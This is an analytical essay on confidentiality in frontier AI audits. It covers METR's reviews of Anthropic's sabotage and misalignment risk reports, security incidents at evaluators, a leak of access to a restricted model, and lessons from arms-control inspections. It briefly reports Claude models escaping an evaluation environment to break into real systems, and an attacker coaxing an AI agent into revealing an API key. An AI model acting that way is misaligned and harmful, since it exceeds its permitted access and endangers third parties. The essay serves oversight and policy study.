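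By November, even the heavily redacted public version of METR's acceleration assessment had given people enough to question Anthropic's position. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the public version with the policy and concludes that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. That week, Anthropic had written in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

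### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year by then, usually with much less access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR saw drafts with and without redactions and agreed that the risk was low. In March 2026, it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. That review (METR, 2026) covered both the argument and the redactions for the public version, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

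METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report was much more critical. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. The staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

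This review shows why evaluators should report separately on a company's conclusion and on the argument for it. A statement that METR agreed the risk was very low would have been true but would have left out a serious criticism. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that something like this was happening.

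The February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, but METR did not use its May review to examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. This is a gap, because an evaluator who has seen both the public and private versions is one of the few people who can tell whether the secrecy was necessary.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, had the most restrictive formal terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. The three METR reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

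Two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, under terms that limited redaction to non-public information. OpenAI had almost the same right to redact the Hugging Face report but removed little that was important to the conclusions. In its four-company pilot, METR reported no important redactions beyond those it had noted.

The wording of a contract therefore did not reliably predict how much the public would see, and what the evaluator had learned may be a better predictor. The October reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so their review probably contained few secrets worth removing. The acceleration team saw details of how the company trains its models. If this pattern holds, evaluators with deeper access will often produce reports with more left out, even when their rights improve.

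The veto can still do harm. An evaluator who knows the company can stop publication may soften a criticism before anyone asks. A veto can also hide the whole review, so outsiders might never learn that a company used it.

### What a second reader could settle

Anthropic could test METR's conclusions without publishing its secrets by letting a second evaluator read the unredacted report. The second team would judge whether the redacted evidence supports what METR wrote about risk. It could also assess how many of the redacted passages would have helped another developer. It would then publish its findings and mark any remaining redactions.

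By reading the report, the second team could check METR's reasoning but not its facts. If METR had copied a figure wrongly, or if Anthropic had given it unrepresentative data, the second team would probably not notice. To catch such errors, it would need some of the original data and the chance to interview staff whom METR had not chosen. It should also estimate the acceleration itself before reading METR's estimate, because people who see an answer first tend to adjust their own towards it.

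If the second team estimated an acceleration of 1.3 and METR still estimated 2, the public would learn how uncertain the figure remains even with private evidence. Agreement between the teams would be less informative if both relied on the same benchmarks, because much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those tasks may not carry over to messier research.

A small second team would add little to the risk of leaks that Anthropic accepted when it gave METR access, and the company was already giving other evaluators access to sensitive information. Anthropic could still object that every extra reader might leak something, and the people most likely to understand the material tend to work with several developers, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI.

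Congress could also subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz endorsed. This would not require the company's consent, but members of Congress would need expert help to interpret measurements that even METR and Anthropic researchers found ambiguous.

Some secrets should also become less sensitive with time. A forecast about a future model is sensitive before the model exists, but much less so once customers have used the model for a year. Anthropic could agree now to let METR publish such items after a fixed delay. Readers could then compare the forecasts with what happened, which would test METR's judgement better than a second opinion based on the same uncertain evidence.

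## Whether audits leak dangerous or valuable information

A developer can object to any audit on the grounds that anyone who sees its secrets might leak them. States have the same worry about weapons inspectors, who could also be spies. The harm depends on what leaks. Information can leak through access, when an evaluator passes it on or an intruder steals it from the evaluator, or through publication, when the audit report contains it.

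### Four things that can escape

| What escapes | Through access | Through publication | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Possible if the evaluator holds a copy or can reach the developer's files | Almost no risk, since an audit report has no need to include weights | States, criminals and rivals with the computing power to run the model |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology or hacking | Possible through test questions, answer keys and the replies of models without safeguards | Possible if the report prints any of these | People trying to build a weapon or plan an attack |
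| Unpatched security flaws | Possible as soon as the evaluator finds one | Likely if the report comes out before the fix | Attackers, until users have the fix |
| Research methods | Possible through training records and conversations with staff | Possible if the report explains its evidence in detail | Rival developers |

The risk of weight theft is a reason to restrict auditors' access but not to keep their findings secret, because a fully confidential audit carries the same risk as a published one with the same access.

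A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this to its models, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The allegation concerned OpenAI's ordinary developer interface, so DeepSeek would not have needed an auditor's access.

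Hazardous knowledge differs from other sensitive information because an audit can create it. A biology evaluator may write difficult questions about viruses with correct answers, and a model without safeguards may produce a working cyberattack during a test. The evaluator then holds a dangerous file that did not exist before. The evaluator can still publish a score without the questions, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

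Research methods are probably the hardest information to contain, because evaluators will still remember how a developer trains its models after they delete its files at the end of a contract.

### The attacks on METR

Evaluators are attractive targets because one organisation may hold several developers' secrets. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year.

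In March, an attacker stole an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models, from a METR researcher. The researcher had been running AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app written largely by AI. A bug had silently turned off the app's Google login, and the attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often cause heavy traffic and strange errors. It also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

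In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fake messages. Around the same time, a bug in one of METR's services left a database of unpublished test results open to queries from outsiders. The database was supposed to cover only publicly available models, but it also contained some data from sensitive ones. METR took the service offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and reported it privately.

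METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. In March this was partly because of good planning, as the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the stolen key worked only on public models. METR was luckier in May, when the hackers tried the faulty service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR called both incidents near-misses, and has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

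This is good evidence that criminals target evaluators, but it gives little idea of how often they succeed, because it comes from one organisation that chose to publish its mistakes. Other evaluators may have had worse incidents without disclosing or noticing them.

### METR's six levels of confidentiality

In February 2026, METR described its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted end, only the people working on a test may know which developer supplied the model, what the model can do or when the test will take place. Only they can send the model prompts or see its replies. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

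The levels appear as labels on documents and chat channels, so staff don't have to remember what is secret. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. The policy also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as betting in a public prediction market on something they have inside knowledge of.

These rules reduce the damage that one careless person or stolen password can do, but they depend on people putting information in the right place. In May, the rules for sensitive data could not protect transcripts that someone had put in the wrong database.

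Restricting who can see information also makes audits worse. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who works at METR, describes an exercise in which one employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and could not discuss it even with their own manager. During work on the *Frontier Risk Report*, only a small group at METR could see all the companies' answers for months. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. An evaluator that keeps information within a small group may therefore miss risks that a more open discussion would have revealed.

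### Leaks through other outsiders

In RUSI's report, the closest case to an evaluator leaking weights is that of Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not get the copies back. Hurel and colleagues describe the recipients as working on safety and security, but Meta had offered LLaMA for research in general and had not asked for an audit of the company. The case is still a strong warning against sending copies of weights to outsiders, but a much weaker argument against letting them study a model on the developer's own computers.

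In April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of details that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group could use the model but is not reported to have copied its weights, despite the article's headline. Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Neither article describes the contractor as an evaluator.

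Contractors have leaked research information too. One working on Anthropic's models exposed guidance about which websites to use in training by leaving it in a folder that anyone could open, though nobody found evidence of misuse. RUSI's examples include no leak of biological test material, but this is only slightly reassuring because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, companies disclose few security incidents.

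Evaluators are also a small part of the leak risk. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos. The six METR staff working inside Anthropic could learn far more than someone who can only use the model, but they are few enough that Anthropic can vet each one and log what they do.

### The safeguards RUSI's taskforce proposed

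RUSI's report came from a taskforce of evaluators, developers and security specialists, which identified seven kinds of security risk from outside access and proposed safeguards for most of them in May 2026. The taskforce held three workshops in late 2025. Thirty-nine experts contributed to the project, and Google supported it.

| Risk | What could happen | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | A secure environment that doesn't allow exports, session logs and staff screening |
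| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Access limited to the task, and checks for suspicious patterns of questions |
| Model manipulation | Someone secretly changes how the model behaves | No separate entry |
| Jailbreak | Someone gets around the model's safeguards | A time limit on testing, and an agreed process for reporting flaws |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaves sensitive material in the open | Tools that block leaks, training, and a duty to report incidents |
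| Credential compromise | Someone steals a password or key | Physical security keys, and a security check of the evaluator before it gets access |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the audit ends | Passwords that expire automatically, and a checklist for closing accounts |

The taskforce would also require evaluators to tell the developer within a set number of hours if they find a dangerous ability. In return, contracts would protect evaluators from legal liability if they act in good faith.

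Most of this is ordinary computer security, and the proposals fit the known incidents fairly well. A secure environment could have prevented the LLaMA leak, because the researchers would not have received copies of the model. A key that expired after a few days would have shortened the March theft from METR.

The gaps in the taskforce's safeguards are more worrying. The taskforce rated permission to modify a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, yet its list of safeguards has no entry for model manipulation. It recommends running any further training in an isolated environment, which would help. The taskforce also made developers responsible for all the technical safeguards, made most other measures a joint responsibility, and left none to evaluators alone. But the March attacker got in through a METR researcher's personal server, which no developer could have secured, so evaluators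 have to control where their own staff store keys.

A badly configured test can do harm even if it leaks no information. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet from an outside evaluation environment and broke into real computer systems.

Laws may not fill these gaps soon. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens, writing for the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argued that rules on AI audits require security but include little about how to achieve it. Tryens favours a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an evaluator can examine a model but not take it away.

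### A detailed report for customers and a short one for the public

Companies that store other people's data can already publish the result of a security audit without publishing details that would help attackers. The American accounting profession has standards for two kinds of report, SOC 2 and SOC 3 (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls).

In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as limits on who can log in to which system. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Companies usually show these reports only to customers and business partners who have signed a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system but leaves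 out the tests and their results, so a company can publish it.

Someone who reads only the SOC 3 report has to trust the auditor's judgement. But the audit criteria are public, and a bank can insist on reading the SOC 2 report before handing over its customers' records. The people with the most at stake can therefore check the details, and everyone else benefits a little from knowing that they can.

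This would work less well for frontier AI, because many of the people at risk are not customers. Someone who might die in an epidemic that a model helped cause has no contract with the developer, so they can't ask for the detailed report. A regulator or a second evaluator would have to read it on the public's behalf.

A certificate also covers less than its name suggests. METR mentioned its SOC 2 Type I certification in its February account of its security, and the attacker stole METR's key the following month. A Type I audit does not test whether controls keep working, and the stolen key was on a server outside METR's own systems, so the theft doesn't mean that the auditors made a mistake.

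### Waiting for a fix

Software companies and security researchers also have a well-tested way to publish dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which confirms it and prepares a fix. The finder publishes the details once the fix is available. Finders often set a deadline so that the company can't delay forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

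The disclosure of the bug in METR's database followed this pattern. The researcher who found it told METR, which took the service offline and paid a reward, and the public learned about it afterwards.

There is evidence for both the deadline and the delay. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Publicity, or the threat of it, seems to make companies work faster. But *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that attacks started sooner and reached more targets when people published a flaw immediately than when they first reported it through more limited channels, although the total number of attacks was about the same.

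Both studies covered ordinary software, where a fix usually exists or soon will. Their findings apply well to a hole in a developer's network but less well to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge, which may never have a complete fix. If publication always had to wait for a fix, a company could keep its worst problems of this kind secret indefinitely.

A better rule for such cases would be to disclose that a problem exists but not how to exploit it. After a fixed period, an evaluator could publish that it got a model to help with a dangerous task in 12 out of 20 attempts, but keep the prompts private for as long as they work. This could encourage some attackers to look for the weakness, but it would also inform customers and regulators and give the company a reason to keep working on the problem.

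### Whether published research helps rivals

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's acceleration assessment because the evidence might have helped other developers move faster. Whether this is a good reason depends on what that evidence was.

A single figure, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, contains no instructions, but it could persuade rivals to spend more on automating their own research. A breakdown of where Anthropic uses its computing power would help them more, because it would suggest which kinds of work are productive. A detailed training method would help most, since a rival could copy it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that companies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated AI research. Companies could do much of this by publishing single figures like METR's, without revealing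 any training methods.

The usual reply to the worry that published details will help rivals is Cotra's point that companies also need those details to copy each other's safety methods. The Planned Obsolescence essay adds that researchers at competing companies are among the people best able to judge whether a practice is dangerous, and have the best incentives to object to it.

Some methods improve both safety and capability. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A company that publishes a technique intended for safety may therefore also help its rivals build more capable models.

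Planned Obsolescence discusses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see nearly all AI research. The essay acknowledges that this would nearly wipe out companies' valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead. Even Plan A would keep model weights and customers' data secret. Each country would receive the other's secrets in exchange for its own, whereas a company that published everything alone would help its rivals without learning anything from them.

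The case for secrecy is strong for training methods but weak for conclusions about risk. Anthropic's redactions partly followed this division, since METR could publish its broadest conclusions. The dispute is over material in between, such as forecasts and measurements that would help both rival developers and people trying to judge the danger.

### When an audit is worth the risk

The chance of a leak grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose, as an illustration, that each evaluator has a 2% chance per year of leaking something important, independently of the others. With four evaluators, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. With ten, it is about 18.3%.

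The 2% figure is invented. METR's two near-misses aren't enough to estimate a real one, and evaluators differ in how much they know and how well they protect it. Leaks also may not be independent, because one can make another more likely. Information stolen from Mercor helped the Discord group find Mythos through a different company.

The developer might also leak the same information. If it had a 10% chance of doing so each year, adding the four evaluators would raise the total chance of a leak to about 17%. The developer's own security would still matter more than that of any one evaluator.

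An audit passes the test on leaks if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm its leaks can be expected to cause:

*reduction in the chance of a disaster × harm from the disaster > added chance of a leak × harm from the leak*

The four evaluators together have a 7.8% chance of a leak. If a leak would do a tenth as much harm as the disaster, the audits need to reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.78 percentage points. If a leak would do a thousandth as much harm, they need to reduce it by more than 0.0078 points.

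All four quantities are uncertain. The harm from a leak ranges from a competitor gaining a few weeks to a criminal group running a dangerous model without safeguards. The reduction in the chance of a disaster may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether the developer acts on the evaluator's findings, which outsiders usually can't confirm. Stricter secrecy, such as siloing information, can reduce both the chance of a leak and the effectiveness of the audit.

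A developer and the public can disagree about whether an audit is worth the risk of a leak, even if they agree on the estimated risks and benefits. The developer bears most of the loss when a rival learns its methods, while the benefit of preventing a disaster goes mostly to other people. An audit may therefore be too risky for the developer's shareholders but still worthwhile for everyone else.

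Weighing the harm from a leak against the safety benefit is easier for some audits than for others. An evaluator checking whether staff followed a release policy needs records and interviews, but not the weights or a list of dangerous biology questions. A leak would do limited harm, so even a small improvement in safety would justify the audit. An evaluator who needs to modify an unreleased model should have to show a larger benefit, and should do the work on computers the developer controls.

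## What arms control inspections show about secrecy

Governments have weighed the value of inspections against the risk of leaks for much longer than AI developers have. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons.

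Coe and Vaynman think the fear that the other side will cheat, the usual explanation for why countries fail to agree on arms control, can't fully explain it, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race, and the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Countries still refuse such inspections, and Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of bargaining to explain why.

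### The condition for a deal

In the model, one country could build new weapons. The other could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. All of this is expensive, so both would gain from a deal in which the first country doesn't build the weapons and the second offers it better terms in their disputes. The first country can also admit inspectors, who have some chance of noticing if it starts building them.

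The inspectors have to see enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the condition is:

*chance of losing the deal × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from being armed − cost of arming*

A country that cheats loses the deal if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns about the new weapons, or if the attempt fails but inspectors notice it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 0.5 and has a 20% chance of bringing a gain of 10, while the deal is worth 3. The expected gain minus the cost is then 1.5, so the chance of losing the deal must be at least 50% to deter cheating. Success accounts for 20 percentage points of that. Since 80% of attempts fail, inspectors must catch at least 37.5% of the failures to supply the other 30 points.

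The inspectors also can't see so much that their own government would rather use the information than keep the peace. Either country could break the deal, and peace has to be worth enough to satisfy both. Roughly:

*value of attacking with what the inspectors learned + value of expelling the inspectors and arming ≤ total value of peace*

More openness makes an attack more attractive, so this condition limits what inspectors may see. A deal is possible only if that limit is at least the minimum needed to deter cheating. In the example, if the inspected country could safely accept inspections that catch 60% of failed attempts, any rate from 37.5% to 60% would work. If it could safely accept only 30%, no inspection scheme would satisfy both countries.

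If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Deals are difficult because inspections can also reveal other secrets kept at the same site. A civilian nuclear reactor has few such secrets, while a weapons factory may have many.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was building without going inside.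 Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level".

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

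Much of this evidence comes from papers that officials wrote for one another, so they probably meant what they wrote about spying. It is weaker evidence that spying explains most failed negotiations, because the researchers chose the cases and a government that disliked a treaty for other reasons could still use spying as an excuse. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) accepts that espionage is a real technical problem but examines why adversaries choose to negotiate.

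### Who learns what

Inspection agreements differ in how much they reveal to inspectors, to other governments and to the public.

| Agreement | What inspectors see | What other governments learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, between the United States and Russia | Missile, submarine and air bases, and the number of warheads on selected missiles | The other party gets detailed data and the inspection results | Total numbers, and further details only if both parties agree or a party publishes its own |
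| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | Nuclear sites, records, samples and camera recordings | Member states get reports on countries of concern, but not the underlying files | Yearly conclusions, and some country reports through release or leaks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants, and possibly any other site after a challenge | Members get summaries, and would get the final report of a challenge inspection | Mostly totals and general summaries |

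In each case, the public learns the least, but at least one government that would gain from exposing a violation learns much more.

### New START

New START came into force in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the hosts could cover them to hide the design. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* recounts that the negotiators settled details as small as the inspectors' right to bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

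The two countries also agreed in advance what they could publish. The rules are in Article VII of the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010):

- Either country could publish the total numbers of deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers.
- Neither could publish map coordinates, site diagrams or the identifying codes of individual weapons unless both agreed.
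- Other information from the inspections and data exchanges also needed both countries' agreement, although each could publish data about its own weapons.

In March 2012, the published totals were 1,737 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,492 for Russia. The public couldn't check these numbers but had good reason to believe them. Russian officers had checked American bases for errors, American officers had done the same in Russia, and either government could have complained if they had found any.

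Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, and its public conclusions became less certain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

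The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. By December there were still no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The two countries had already found a level of openness that both could accept, but Russia made its return depend on the United States ending its support for Ukraine. This suggests that spying is not the only serious obstacle, and that even if good rules on secrecy make inspections possible, a government may still not want them.

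### Nuclear safeguards and Iran

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It keeps details of their facilities confidential but publishes yearly conclusions, such as whether all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Its reports on countries of concern go to member states and its 35-country board.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) confidential reports often don't stay secret for long. On November 13, 2026, journalists from two news agencies saw a confidential report on Iran the day the IAEA sent it out. Iran had not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. One concern was an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on June 12, 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters'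 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted the IAEA's admission that it did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contained nuclear material.

An AI evaluator could learn from the IAEA, which listed what it couldn't establish and did not claim that Iran was building a bomb or that the risk was low. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

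According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency that it could not discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that inspectors' information must stay confidential.

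Coe and Vaynman describe this danger. A country whose sites have been bombed has a real reason to hide the location of its next site. But a country secretly making weapons would give the same reason, so outsiders can't infer much from the refusal alone. The same is true when a developer cites security to turn down a request for access.

### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most carefully designed procedure for inspecting sensitive buildings. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country.

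1. The accusing country sends its evidence to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, but three-quarters of its members would have to vote to do so.
2. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can't refuse the inspection.
3. The country takes the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. They can then monitor vehicles leaving, which makes it harder to remove evidence.
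4. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. They must get inside no later than 108 hours after arriving in the country.
5. The country may protect unrelated secrets. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them.
6. If it withholds full access, the country must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.
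7. The inspectors report what they found and how much access and cooperation they got. The final report goes to all members.

The fifth and sixth steps together make up managed access. For example, a factory owner could cover a secret production machine but let inspectors test its waste. The inspectors would learn whether the machine had made nerve gas without learning how it worked.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also have held back because they feared revealing their intelligence, provoking a request in return or embarrassing themselves if the inspectors found nothing. Nobody can tell how much each factor mattered, so the procedure remains a useful but untested design. The OPCW has used milder versions of managed access in its routine inspections, mainly at sites that countries have declared.

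### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its inspectors. This gave UNSCOM expertise that the UN lacked, but it also allowed spies to join the teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

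Inspectors had good reasons to visit the places Saddam most wanted to protect. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. In recordings captured later, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was still hiding weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British planes bombed Iraq, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. The United States invaded four months later.

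Coe and Vaynman think that a deal, and therefore peace, would have been possible if the inspections had not threatened the regime. That goes further than the evidence, since the United States also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Iraq had also earned some of the suspicion by hiding most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. But the misuse of UNSCOM clearly did harm by giving Iraq a legitimate reason to obstruct the inspectors, which made it harder to tell whether Iraq also had an illegitimate one.

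UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from governments, but the UN had UNSCOM's successor employ its own staff. AI evaluators face a similar but smaller problem of divided loyalty when their staff come from a developer, hope to work for one, or also work for a government.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995, negotiators worked on an additional agreement that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories. Officials from a new international body would have visited a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

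The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would be unlikely to catch a cheat but could expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. Drug companies worried about losing valuable microbe strains and production methods.

These objections correspond to the two conditions in Coe and Vaynman's model. A fermentation tank can make vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and production may need only a small room, so inspectors would have to look closely and often in places full of commercial secrets. Perhaps no scheme could have met both conditions. But critics thought the draft would still have been useful, and blamed American negotiators for some of the limits on access that weakened it.

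Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. The government considered the work legal, but some arms control experts disagreed. Secrecy about defence had therefore also kept other countries from questioning whether the United States was complying.

### Secrets that governments share with inspectors

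Inspectors often depend on spies for information, such as the location of an undeclared site. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes the "disclosure dilemma" this creates. A government that exposes a violation can help to stop it, but may also reveal how it found out. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but kept the information to themselves.

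Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international body can help by acting as a "bank vault" that receives intelligence, checks it and acts on it without showing it to everyone. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the IAEA's board saw American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board then backed the agency's demand to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused.

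*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Governments have an obvious reason to share more with a body that can keep secrets, but the fall in undeclared facilities could also have other causes, including the end of the Cold War and the stronger inspection powers that followed the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme.

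This is some of the best evidence for confidentiality in any field, and it could apply to AI. A company might warn a trusted evaluator about a dangerous technique that it would never describe in public, and an intelligence agency might tell the evaluator about a secret data centre. But governments choose what intelligence to share, so they can expose their enemies' violations and stay quiet about their friends'. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considered intelligence sharing critical to arms control but risky both for the agencies that share it and for the inspectors who receive it. An AI evaluator that relied on tips from developers would mostly hear about those developers' rivals.

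Carnegie and Carson also argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules. When countries learn that cheating is more common or more threatening than they thought, they may see less reason to comply. AI developers could react the same way if they learned that their competitors were ignoring safety policies. But the argument for silence is weaker for AI, because the IAEA can report a violation privately to 35 governments, while most AI evaluators have no comparable body to tell.

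### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Arms control has worked for decades without making its files public, and people who favour confidential audits can fairly cite this. But the files are mostly kept secret from the public, not from the rival government. To check Russia's warhead count, the United States sent its own officers, who had every reason to look for violations, and compared their findings with satellite images. It did not rely on a private check by a reputable firm that Russia had hired.

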